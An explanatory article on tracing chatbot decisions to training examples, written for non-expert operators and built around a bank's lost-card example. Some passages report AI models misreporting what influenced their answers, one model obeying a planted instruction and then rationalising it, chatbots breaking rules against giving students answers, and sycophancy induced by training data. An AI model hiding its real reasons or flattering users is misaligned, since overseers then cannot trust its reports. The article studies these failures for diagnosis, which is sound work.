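# Tracing a chatbot's decisions to its training examples, and what this offers non-expert operators

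## How chatbots learn from examples, and what tracing a decision means

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that converses with people in text or speech. Companies use chatbots for technical support, travel booking and banking, and others serve as language tutors or game characters. The oldest chatbots followed hand-written rules. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing whatever the person typed. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015) observed in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that commercial systems still relied heavily on such rules half a century later. In a data-driven chatbot, a training procedure instead sets the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a statistical model, so that the model's outputs fit a collection of examples.

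When a rule-based chatbot makes a mistake, an engineer can look up the faulty rule and read it. A data-driven chatbot has no such rules, only parameters, often billions of them, that nobody wrote by hand. But people can read the examples it was trained on, many of which people wrote, collected or labelled. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to one output of a trained model.

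People who want such an estimate usually have one of three roles. The developer trains the model. The operator runs the chatbot and is responsible for what it says, usually without any training in machine learning. The end user types to the chatbot. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company's Claude models should behave, uses nearly the same division: Anthropic trains the model, operators build products on it and take responsibility for its appropriate use there, and users interact with those products. According to the document, operators often do not follow conversations as they happen. One party can also hold two roles, such as a programmer who builds an app and is its only user. In *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations*, Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues (2023) use "end-user" more broadly, for anyone who works with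 a model without building it. One of their end-users passed employees' simple questions on to a company chatbot, which is closer to an operator's job.

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot for its card customers. A customer writes, "I lost my card, can you send a new one?" The chatbot treats the message as a request to replace a card and orders a new one. The bank's customer-service team, which is the operator here, wanted it to block the card first, because whoever finds a lost card may be able to spend with it. The chatbot's reading is understandable, since the customer did ask for a new card, but it is the wrong one for the bank. The team would like to know which training examples led to this reading, and whether different examples would have changed it.

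### The parts of a task chatbot

The classic design for a chatbot that carries out tasks splits the work among four components. At every turn of the conversation, they run in a fixed order, each using the output of the one before. *ESAinsTOD* (2026), a paper on training such systems, gives these steps as formulas.

The intent classifier runs first and assigns the customer's message to a category of request, called an intent, such as "block card" or "replace card". To train it, developers need messages paired with the correct intents. Serban and colleagues describe one way to get these pairs, by recording people carrying out the task in writing and then having annotators label every message. In a complicated domain, the annotators may need training before they agree often enough. The classifier produces a probability for each intent on the list, but its decision is a single label.

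A state tracker then updates a record of what the conversation has established so far, usually a set of slots with values. In the survey's example of a railway timetable service, the slots are departure city, arrival city and departure time. A bank might use one slot for the card concerned and another for whether it is lost or damaged. The tracker learns from conversations in which people have marked the correct state, and its decisions are the values it enters in the slots.

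The policy uses that record to pick the next action, such as asking the customer a question, querying a database or ordering a new card. Its training examples pair states with responses. The last component, the reply generator, turns the chosen action into a sentence. Many commercial systems have done this with hand-written templates, where the program fills in a name or a date, but developers can also train a model to choose the phrasing, in which case the decision is a choice of words.

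Developers train each of these components on its own data, which makes a mistake easier to locate. The bank's team can ask which label the classifier gave the lost-card message. If it was "replace card", the policy responded correctly to that label, and the team can search the classifier's labelled messages. If it was "block card" and the system still ordered a new card, the team can search the state tracker's or the policy's training data instead.

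### One language model in place of four parts

Early customer-service chatbots, built with tools such as Microsoft's LUIS or Rasa, followed this pipeline. According to *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025), it was appealing because people could interpret what the system was doing and a company could attach its business rules to each intent. Researchers then began to train the parts jointly. Once models such as GPT-2 and T5 had been trained on large amounts of general text, a single neural network could do all four jobs. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) calls this change a turning point.

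The networks that now do this are large language models. Such a model takes in the conversation so far and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Serban and colleagues explain how earlier systems of this type differ from the pipeline. Developers no longer need to label intents or states, since the training data can be plain conversations, and one training objective governs all the parameters at once. Serban and colleagues also point out that a model that learns to reproduce conversations word by word has to learn to simulate the speakers in them.

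What counts as a decision is less obvious in this design, because no component emits the label "replace card". The model produces a reply of perhaps thirty tokens, each with its own probability, and two or three of them may make the difference between ordering a card and blocking one. Often the clearest candidate is an action outside the text. Developers commonly give a language model access to tools, which are functions such as ordering a card that the model triggers by producing a structured command. *clem:todd* (2025), a framework for comparing task chatbots, includes a system in which one model conducts the whole conversation and issues such commands itself. For the bank, the command that orders the card would be a natural decision to trace.

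The same framework includes chatbots that keep the old division into parts but use a language model, with separate written instructions, for each part. These chatbots again produce an intent label that an operator can read. The label comes from the written instructions and everything the language model learned before the bank used it, not from a set of labelled messages as it does with a trained classifier.

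### Where a language model meets data

A language model learns in stages, and each stage uses a different kind of example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages in unusual detail, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage along with the models.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The Olmo 3 models learned to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, taken largely from crawled sources and including a large collection of academic PDFs. The developers then trained them on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom them to long documents. An example in these stages is a document or part of one. The second batch already includes some instruction-following material, so general reading and practice at being an assistant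 are not sharply separated.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Most pair a request with a suitable response, and developers use them to turn a text predictor into something that answers questions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that followed the Olmo 3 procedure for this stage, used 2.1 million examples. About 302,000 of them came from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real people and a chatbot. A bank that has a developer adapt a model to its service records would be adding its own fine-tuning stage.

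Each example in preference data instead contains a prompt and two replies, one preferred and one rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, so an example can affect a chatbot's behaviour through the reply it discourages as much as through the one it encourages. *Alignment Pretraining* used 150,000 of these preference pairs.

In reward training (reinforcement learning), the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring replies, but no replies to copy. The model generates its own replies, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the model learns from text it produced itself. Ettinger and colleagues used this method for general chat and for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

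If the bank's chatbot runs on a language model, its preference for sending a new card could have started at any of these points. A few fine-tuning conversations might show a clerk ordering replacements, or preference data might have rewarded granting requests exactly as worded. Finding out depends first on access to the data. Every stage of Olmo 3's development is open to inspection. Much less is public about commercial models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens and lists broad types of content, including software code, synthetic text, and the prompts and preference data from reinforcement learning. A bank that builds on such a model can search the examples it contributed but depends on the developer for the rest.

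### Influence: training again without one example

"Contributed to" needs a definition that someone could check, and the standard one is an experiment. Train the model on all the data. Remove one example, train again in the same way, and see how the output in question has changed. This is leave-one-out retraining. Nguyen and colleagues state it as a formula, which with slightly simpler symbols reads:

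influence of example *j* on decision *z* = *L*(*z*; θ without *j*) − *L*(*z*; θ)

Here θ is the set of parameters the model has after training on the full data, and "θ without *j*" is the set it has after training on the same data without example *j*. *L* is the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the decision a high probability and large when the probability is low. The formula is the loss on the decision without example *j* minus the loss with it.

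A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability. Suppose a model gives an output a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.11. After retraining without one example, the probability falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to about 0.69. The example's influence is the difference, about 0.58. A positive influence means the example supported the output, since the output became less likely without it. A negative influence means the example worked against the output, and an influence near zero means it made little difference. An influential example isn't necessarily a bad one. For instance, a customer's request to replace a worn-out card, correctly labelled "replace card", might well push the lost-card message towards the wrong intent.

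The idea is older than chatbots. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, trace it to statistical work by Cook and Weisberg published in 1982. Current papers often widen it slightly. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the aim as estimating how an output would change if an example were left out of training or given more or less weight. Both versions concern cause and effect, which separates influence from resemblance. A training message can share most of its words with the customer's message and still have had almost no effect on the label. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about language models, and treats full retraining as the true measure of influence, against which to check methods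 that need less computation.

Measuring an example's influence by retraining the model without it is slow and noisy, so cheaper methods are necessary. Training involves chance, in the parameters' starting values and in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can give slightly different models, and this variation can hide the effect of a single example. *LoRIF* (2026) measured the influence of 50 examples in a set of 1,024 text sequences. For each of 50 random starts, the researchers trained one model on the full set and 50 models with one example missing each. All the models in a group shared the same starting values and order of examples, so the missing example was the only planned difference. Even this small experiment took 2,550 training runs. For a large model, the method is too expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of training their 32-billion-parameter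 reasoning model once at about $2.75 million, and measuring the influence of a single pretraining document this way would mean paying most of that again.

Zhang and colleagues note that removing examples one at a time overlooks how they interact, even if the effect of each removal is measured perfectly. If the bank's data contain the same misleading message twice, removing either copy may change very little because the other remains.

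### Other explanations of the same decision

Leave-one-out influence addresses one "why" question about a chatbot's output, and operators will encounter several others with similar names. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between attribution to training data, to features of the input, and to a model's internal components, such as single neurons.

Explanations of the input show which words of the message mattered. In *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021) remove parts of a message and measure how the probability of each part of the reply changes. This can link passages that have no words in common, such as "How are you today?" and the "good" in the answer. On the lost-card message, such a test might show that the label depends on "send a new one" and hardly at all on "lost". That would be useful to know and needs no retraining, but it would not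 explain why those words affect this classifier so much. The bank also cannot edit its customers' messages, though it can edit its training examples.

Retrieved documents can also be mistaken for the training sources behind an answer. Many chatbots search a collection of texts, such as a bank's help pages, before they reply, and some show the source as a citation. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish a source that supports an answer from a training source that caused it. In their running example, a model is asked for the diameter of the moon and answers 3,475 kilometres. An astronomy page can confirm the figure whether or not the model trained on it. When the answer is wrong, they argue, checking it against outside sources will expose the error but gives little help in correcting the model. Attribution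 methods also sometimes flag training texts whose content is unrelated to the answer. A retrieved page can itself cause a reply, because the system gives the model the page's text along with the question. An operator can test for that by removing the page and asking again.

Finally, one can ask the chatbot to explain its decision. The explanation is also generated text, and may not match what produced the first reply. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether language models name a piece of supplied information when, and only when, their answer depends on it. Most of the eleven leading models tested usually didn't mention the information their answers depended on. The test covered material in the prompt, such as a user's suggestion; training examples are further removed from the reply. If the bank's chatbot explains that it ordered a new card because the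 customer asked for one, that may be a fair summary of the message, but it doesn't give the team a training example to correct.

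## What people who run chatbots without machine-learning training need to know

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer, even if nobody there has noticed the mistake. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to another page on the site, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid the full price and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada would not refund the difference. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the reply, an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

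Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and customers had no reason to check one part against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

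Tracing the reply to training data would probably not have helped Air Canada win. The ruling was about the care the airline took beforehand, and tracing can begin only after someone notices a wrong reply. Anyone could have found the error by comparing the reply with the page it linked to, without knowing anything about the model. There may also have been no training data to trace. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI. If an employee had typed the reply into a template, another employee could have corrected it. Tracing would have helped with the promised update if a model had learned the claim from examples, such as old service conversations in which staff accepted late applications. The airline could then have removed those conversations before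 retraining the model.

To deal with a reply like this one, an operator has to notice that it is wrong, find out why the chatbot gave it, decide what to change, and answer to the customer.

### Knowing when a reply is wrong

Between June and September 2023, Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, for 30 to 60 minutes each, about whether training examples would be useful to them. Most worked in fields that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as health care and employment. Six developed models and four used them. Three of the users worked with chatbots, two in human resources and one in health. None of the ten was familiar with training data attribution, so they were reacting to an idea rather than describing experience with a tool. The researchers recruited from their own contacts, and ten people are too few to show how common any of these views is.

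The users' greatest difficulty was knowing how far to trust an answer. One of the human-resources workers used a chatbot to learn about unfamiliar topics, so could not tell whether its answers were right. The other, who referred employees to a company chatbot, said employees often failed to ask it the right questions. When the interviewers described training data attribution, the chatbot users were interested in examples that would add information about their request or help them ask better questions.

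Attribution is not designed for either purpose. An influential training example may be false, so finding it does not show that the answer is correct. The second human-resources worker imagined the chatbot explaining why a poor question could not get a good answer, which is advice about wording and need not involve a training example. The fourth user, a doctor who worked with diagnostic predictions, did want to see similar cases to judge how far to trust a prediction. But the doctor also called curiosity about training data a luxury and said there was no time for back-and-forth with the system.

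Operators are often better placed than these users to judge a reply. The bank's team knows to block a lost card before replacing it. A developer may not know this, and one telecommunications developer in the interviews said that people on the business side had to say whether the model was doing the right thing. But the bank's team doesn't have time to read thousands of conversations to find the wrong replies.

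Han, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Democratizing Chatbot Debugging*, built a tool that looks for inappropriate chatbot replies in transcripts. It labels each message with a dialogue act, which is what the speaker is doing, such as answering a question, making a request or complaining. A random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses these labels and other features to classify each of the chatbot's replies as appropriate, neutral or inappropriate. Two researchers had labelled 8,987 replies from interview chatbots by hand. Tested on a fifth of this data, the tool was right 91.0% of the time, compared with 90.6% for a much larger neural network, and it trained in 11.6 seconds rather than nearly two hours. It did less well on inappropriate replies, which matter most to an operator. It found 82% of them, and about a fifth of the replies it flagged as inappropriate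 were not. Because it also uses what the user writes after each reply, it suits a review of past conversations better than a live check.

Operators can also look for wrong replies before customers see them. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, followed 87 higher-education staff who took an online course and built 214 chatbots by writing instructions in plain language. The builders repeatedly tested and revised only 14% of the chatbots, and gave 19% no substantive test. Thirty-six chatbots reached end users, and a quarter of those chatbots' replies departed from the builders' instructions. The builders had tested 91% of the routine ways that end users later used the chatbots. End users also attempted 23 combinations of chatbot and type of misuse, such as students trying to get a tutoring chatbot to give them the answers, but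 the builders had tested only six of these.

In a small sample of 36 chatbots, those whose builders had tested more did not fail less often. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the builders were testing the wrong things, because a teacher who tries out a tutoring chatbot naturally acts like a cooperative student. Tracing would not have found the untested failures, because it starts from a reply the chatbot has already given.

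### Finding out why

People ask "why" when they have the chance, but they rarely think to ask for examples. Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, trained a model to predict whether a passenger would have survived the sinking of the Titanic, and built a chatbot to answer questions about it. They analysed 621 conversations. People asked for a general explanation in 73 of them, and in 72 they asked a "what if" question, such as what would happen if they had travelled first class. In 54 they asked about the data as a whole, such as how many women survived. Nobody asked about passengers similar to themselves, although most participants came from the data-science community and should have been more likely than most to think of it. Similar cases may still be useful as an explanation, since the doctor in the interviews wanted them, but an operator is unlikely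 to ask for them unprompted.

Some software highlights the region of an X-ray that led to a prediction. The doctor also complained that this did not explain why the model predicted one lung condition and not another. The bank's team would likewise want to know why the chatbot chose "replace card" over "block card".

*ChatrEx* (Khurana, Alamzadeh and Chilana, 2021) presents explanations that make this sort of comparison. Its chatbots helped people with tasks in a spreadsheet program, and sometimes failed because a request was ambiguous or impossible. The person could then ask for an explanation. One design showed it in the chat window, giving training examples for the parts of the request that the chatbot had recognised. For the part it had not recognised, it listed the closest alternatives, each with a percentage match. A second design presented similar material as a tour of the spreadsheet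 itself. Fourteen participants tried both designs, along with a chatbot that highlighted the words it had and had not recognised, and one that offered only web links. The table shows how many of the 14 participants rated each design favourably.

| | Examples in the chat window | Tour of the spreadsheet | Highlighted words | Web links only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 11 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Helped to recognise the reason for the breakdown | 13 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
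| Helped to choose the next step | 9 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Trustworthy | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

These results are encouraging for showing people examples, but they provide little evidence about tracing. The prototypes simulated the breakdowns, matched requests by keywords and filled in templates from a database prepared in advance. The study did not calculate which training examples had influenced the chatbot, or test whether participants trusted it more when it deserved more trust. The participants were also end users who wanted to rephrase a request and had no way to change the chatbot. They knew that something had gone wrong because the chatbot displayed an error message, whereas the bank's chatbot orders the new card without displaying one.

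The 2023 debugging tool can explain a wrong reply even when the chatbot gives no error message. In one example, an interview chatbot asked about hobbies, the user answered "dance", and the chatbot replied that it had no feet. The tool compares the dialogue acts on both sides and reports that the chatbot treated an answer as a request. For the lost card, a similar tool might report that the chatbot treated a message reporting a loss as a simple order. An operator could follow that explanation, but the team would still need to find the training examples that caused the misreading. Han and colleagues had not yet tested the explanations with the non-technical designers they were meant for.

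### Knowing what to change

An operator can understand a fault without knowing how to correct it. Before building the debugging tool, members of the same team interviewed five students who had just designed their first chatbot. *Designing Effective Interview Chatbots* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that almost all wanted a score for their chatbot, but almost all said they still would not know what to do with one. They asked for specific suggestions and examples of real conversations. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) found the same frustration among non-technical people who used language models to explain why a coding agent had failed. One participant said the models explained things well, "but I still don't know what to tell my team to change."

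The 2021 team then built the tool the students had asked for, iChatProfile, which analyses past conversations, scores the chatbot, suggests changes and shows a few typical exchanges that went badly. Ten students tried to improve the same interview chatbot, five with the tool and five with only the answers from 128 earlier interviews. The group with the tool made 99 changes, compared with 20 by the group without it. Nobody in the second group read all 128 interviews, and one student picked a feature because it took up a large area of the screen. The resulting chatbots were then tried by 1,349 people. Of those who used the first group's chatbots, 78% finished the interview, compared with 74% for the second group's. Positive sentiment was 66% for the first group's chatbots and 45% for the second's.

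With five designers in each group, some of that difference may come from the individual designers, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the scores and suggestions. The designers said they used the suggestions to decide what to do and the example conversations to work out how to do it. One designer saw people refusing to answer "Where are you located?" and reworded the question to ask only for a city. The examples were excerpts from the chatbot's own conversations, which an operator can often get without access to training data.

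Training examples become useful when the operator, or a developer working for them, can change them. The developers interviewed by Nguyen and colleagues spent much of their time on data. They reported wrong or missing labels, dates in the wrong format and outdated data, and were interested in using attribution to find such faults. One developer in health care doubted that finding a single example in a large dataset would tell anyone much, and thought relevant groups of examples would be more informative. This objection is strong for a language model trained on trillions of tokens, but weaker for a bank's intent classifier, where a handful of mislabelled messages about lost cards could plausibly change the decision. Even then, the team would want to see all of those messages.

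Many operators now have only written instructions and no training examples of their own, as did the builders that Xiao and colleagues studied. In 92% of the cases where end users got a chatbot to give away answers, the chatbot's instructions already included a rule against giving direct answers. The model had not followed the rule, perhaps because of its earlier training, which the builders could not inspect. About a third of the instructions included worked examples for the chatbot to imitate. An operator can delete one of these and ask the same question again without retraining the model, because it rereads the instructions in each conversation.

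Rewriting instructions is also difficult. In *Why Johnny can't prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that non-experts tried instructions haphazardly, expected the chatbot to respond as a person would, and drew general conclusions too readily. Reviewing earlier research in *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2025) add that non-experts often revise instructions with one situation in mind and make the chatbot worse in others. Their system generates further situations for people to consider before they accept a change. In an online experiment, participants found that these situations revealed more room for improvement than ordinary test cases did.

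Changing training data carries the same risk. If the bank removes every message that led the chatbot to treat the lost-card request as "replace card", the chatbot may start blocking the cards of customers whose card is merely worn out. *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for language models, argues that people cannot locate and patch a model's errors as they would a bug in ordinary software. Tracing can make the errors easier to locate, but somebody still has to retrain the model to fix them and check that it handles other requests as well as before.

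### Accounting for a reply

After an error, a customer or regulator may want to know what the chatbot said, whether it was true, and what the operator has done about it. In *Moffatt*, the customer's screenshot showed what the chatbot had said, and the airline's own webpage showed that it was wrong. Operators may not always have such clear evidence. The platform in the education study stored every conversation but no accessible history of changes to the instructions, so a builder who had revised a chatbot might be unable to show which instructions had produced an earlier reply.

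In a more recent case, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable on 9 June 2026 for AI-written summaries that linked two publishers to scams. The consultant Carl Heaton reports in *You can't blame the AI* (2026) that the cited sources contained none of these connections, and that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the sources. Google said it would challenge the judgment, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). Tracing might help a developer investigate where such a connection came from, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, wherever the words came from.

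If an operator traces an error to particular training examples, corrects them and confirms that the chatbot's behaviour has changed, they can give a regulator a specific account of the repair. This is more useful than an explanation generated by the chatbot. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) argues that fluent explanations from language models often leave people with no reliable way to test what would change an output or to work out who is responsible for it.

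The table lists what operators need and whether training examples can provide it.

| What the operator needs | Can training examples provide it? |
|---|---|
| To notice a wrong reply | No. This takes testing, transcript review and customer complaints. |
| To judge whether a reply is true | No. An influential example can be wrong. The operator has to check the reply against a reliable source. |
| To learn why the chatbot chose one reading over another | Yes, if someone has access to the training data and can test whether the examples mattered. |
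| To find something to correct | Yes, if the fault is in data that the operator or developer can change. No, if it is in a template, the instructions or a retrieved page. |
| To know what else a correction will affect | No. This takes retraining and tests on other requests. |
| To help people ask better questions | Partly. Examples can show which requests the chatbot handles well. |
| To answer to a customer or regulator | Partly. Examples can help to explain an error and its repair, but they do not replace records of what the chatbot said, or evidence of care taken beforehand. |

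## Deciding exactly what to trace

A wrong reply may have nothing to do with the training data. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted a run of offensive replies. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a software update had brought back outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Grok's developer, xAI, ran several ablations (removing a part and observing what changes) to find the lines responsible. The software developer Willison (2025) reproduced the company's list of three, one of which told Grok to reply "just like a human". A search of the training data might well have turned up offensive text, but the quick fix was to delete the instructions.

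### Ruling out other causes

The bank's team should therefore check four other causes first, since they are easier to test and usually easier to fix. To test each one, the team changes only one thing and resends the customer's message.

| Possible cause | Test on the lost-card message |
|---|---|
| A hand-written rule | Switch the rule off, or send the message straight to the classifier or language model. |
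| The system prompt (the instructions placed ahead of every conversation) | Delete or reword one instruction at a time. |
| A retrieved document | Withhold the help page about replacement cards. |
| The conversation so far | Send the message in a new conversation. If the mistake disappears, restore the old conversation and replace the chatbot's earlier replies one at a time with something neutral. |

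The operator may not control the whole system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that several parties can change it at any time without users seeing, and that people can mistake the prompt's effects for traits of the model. So the team should also ask its supplier what changed around the date of the reply.

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so one different reply proves little. To test whether a piece of information had influenced an answer, Zhou and colleagues removed the information and asked the question four more times. They counted it as influential if the model gave the same answer at most once, and as not influential if the model gave the same answer three or four times. They treated two out of four as inconclusive.

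The team should also rerun the conversation unchanged to see whether the mistake recurs. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that reading a transcript cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it, and that even a rerun can mislead. They saved 24 points in simulated tasks where tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same point always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 cases at a low failure rate and in 20 at a higher one. The copies lacked the original's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. To rerun its conversation faithfully, the bank also needs a test account that matches the customer's account as it was before the chatbot ordered the card.

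A chatbot's earlier replies are a common cause of poor later ones. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole request at once. They replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's later messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, although most individual replacements changed nothing. Some of the improvement could have come from trying again, so they also replayed 40 conversations unedited. Compared with those replays, 57 of 219 replacements helped and 35 did harm. Because the user's messages were recorded, the test also can't show how a real customer might have responded to the changed reply.

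A positive result from one of these tests doesn't rule out the training data as a cause. If deleting "fulfil requests promptly" stops the chatbot from ordering the card, the instruction mattered, but training may explain why the model took it so literally. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that Anthropic's published system prompts suppressed many unwanted habits that Claude models had picked up in training. Removing a whole prompt can therefore expose a fault that the prompt was suppressing, which is a good reason to delete one line at a time. As with training examples, though, this can miss causes that work together.

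### Why asking the chatbot is not enough

Asking the chatbot what it relied on would be quicker, but its answer can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this with trivia questions. They included a suggestion such as "I think the answer is X", and told the model to finish with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none". Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered "none" for 97 to 98% of the suggestions that had in fact influenced it. Some larger models instead named suggestions that had not influenced them. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had mattered, but also in 65% of those where it had not. A plausible explanation is no better evidence. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 followed a planted instruction to leave out Abraham Lincoln, then justified the omission with the kind of reasons a historian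 might give.

Zhou and colleagues then trained models to report their sources more accurately. Their method, CREDIT, collects a model's own answers, reruns each question without the supplied information, and corrects only the final line of each answer to match the results. The model then trains on the corrected answers. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential items a model names and the share of irrelevant items it leaves out. Guessing scores 0.50. Qwen3-8B's score on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90.

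The gains carried over only partly to other kinds of information. Qwen3-8B's score went from 0.62 to 0.63 for notes in the system prompt, where operators write their instructions. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting its use of search results.

### Choosing the component and the turn

If the mistake persists through these tests, the team should find where it happened. In a chatbot with separate parts, they should trace the first wrong output, because tracing the final sentence would lead to examples of how to phrase an order confirmation.

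The same applies to turns. Suppose the chatbot had first offered a new card, then asked for an address, and only then placed the order. The misreading would have happened two turns before the order. *ReplayRCA* (2026) counts a diagnosis as right only if correcting the named step makes the task succeed. Existing tests of failure diagnosis had compared diagnoses with labels assigned by people or models. The paper cites a finding that always blaming the last step scored 67 to 96% on those tests, but near chance on failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm. In a related approach, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) makes the model choose again at one step and measures how the range of outcomes shifts.

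If replacing an earlier reply fixes the mistake, that reply becomes the thing to trace, because the chatbot wrote it and training may have shaped it.

### Choosing the target

The influence formula measures a change in the loss on a decision, so someone has to specify that decision, called the target. The choice of target can change which training examples the formula identifies for the same mistake.

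| Target | Question it answers for the bank |
|---|---|
| Loss of the whole reply | Which examples made this reply, with all its wording, more likely? |
| Probability of one label | Which examples made "replace card" more likely? |
| A few decisive words, or one command | Which examples made the chatbot more likely to order a card at this point? |
| Gap between the reply given and the reply wanted | Which examples made ordering a card more likely relative to blocking the old one? |

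The whole reply is the easiest target to set up but often the least useful, because its loss is the sum of the losses on all its tokens. If the chatbot wrote "Of course! I've ordered a new card, and it should arrive within five working days", most of the tokens concern politeness and delivery, so conversations about delivery times could rank above the ones that taught the chatbot to skip the block.

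Narrowing the target to a few words helps if the reply could still have gone another way at those words. In "I've ordered a new card", "ordered" is a better target than "card", because "card" is almost certain after "I've ordered a new" and tracing it reveals little about the decision. If the chatbot issues a command to order the card, the team can trace that command instead and avoid questions of wording.

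To use the gap, the team also needs an alternative. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of language-model failures, gives a procedure for single tokens. At the point of failure, the researchers look through the model's ten most probable tokens for one that would have led to a better reply. If there is none, they check the ten most probable tokens of a stronger related model. If that also fails, they choose a token by hand. The bank's team might find "blocked" a few places below "ordered" in its own model's list.

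Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, applied the same idea to whole outputs, such as news summaries with the wrong name in them:

contrastive influence of example *j* = influence of *j* on the output given − influence of *j* on the output wanted

A person corrects the faulty output with as few changes as possible, so that the difference between the two versions reflects the error and not the style. Ladhak and colleagues reasoned that making a wrong output less likely does not necessarily make the right one more likely, because the probability can shift to many other outputs. In their tests, comparing the two versions made planted errors much easier to find.

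They considered tracing the gap between two labels unnecessary for classifiers with few labels. That is true with two labels, since whatever one loses the other gains, but a bank's classifier may have dozens of intents. Suppose it gives the lost-card message 55% for "replace card", 30% for "block card" and 15% for everything else. Without training message A, the figures become 45, 28 and 27. Without message B, they become 50, 40 and 10. If the target is the probability of "replace card", A matters more, because removing it lowers that probability by ten points and removing B lowers it by five. But the probability lost by removing A goes to unrelated intents. Removing B narrows the gap between the two labels from 25 points to 10, while removing A narrows it only to 17, so a team that wants the card blocked should look at B first.

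### Tracing a trait across many replies

Sometimes the complaint is broader than one reply. The bank might feel that its chatbot agrees to whatever customers ask. No single reply shows this pattern, and tracing one reply tends to return training examples that share its topic or wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on test examples with a direction inside the model.

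As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them. The strength of a trait in a text *x* is then:

trait score(*x*) = **v** · **a**(*x*)

Here **a**(*x*) is the list of activations at one layer, **v** is the direction for the trait, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. An ordinary influence function estimates how giving a training example more weight would change the loss on a test reply, whereas Concept Influence estimates the resulting change in the trait score. The method still needs text to score, and the researchers used replies in which the fine-tuned model had displayed the trait most strongly.

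To test Concept Influence, the researchers fine-tuned two models on four datasets, each half ordinary and half harmful. The harmful halves contained biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or faulty arithmetic. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, trained again and had another language model rate the result for "evil" and sycophancy. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest reduced these traits more than removing those picked by ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a more "evil" model than training on the full mixture.

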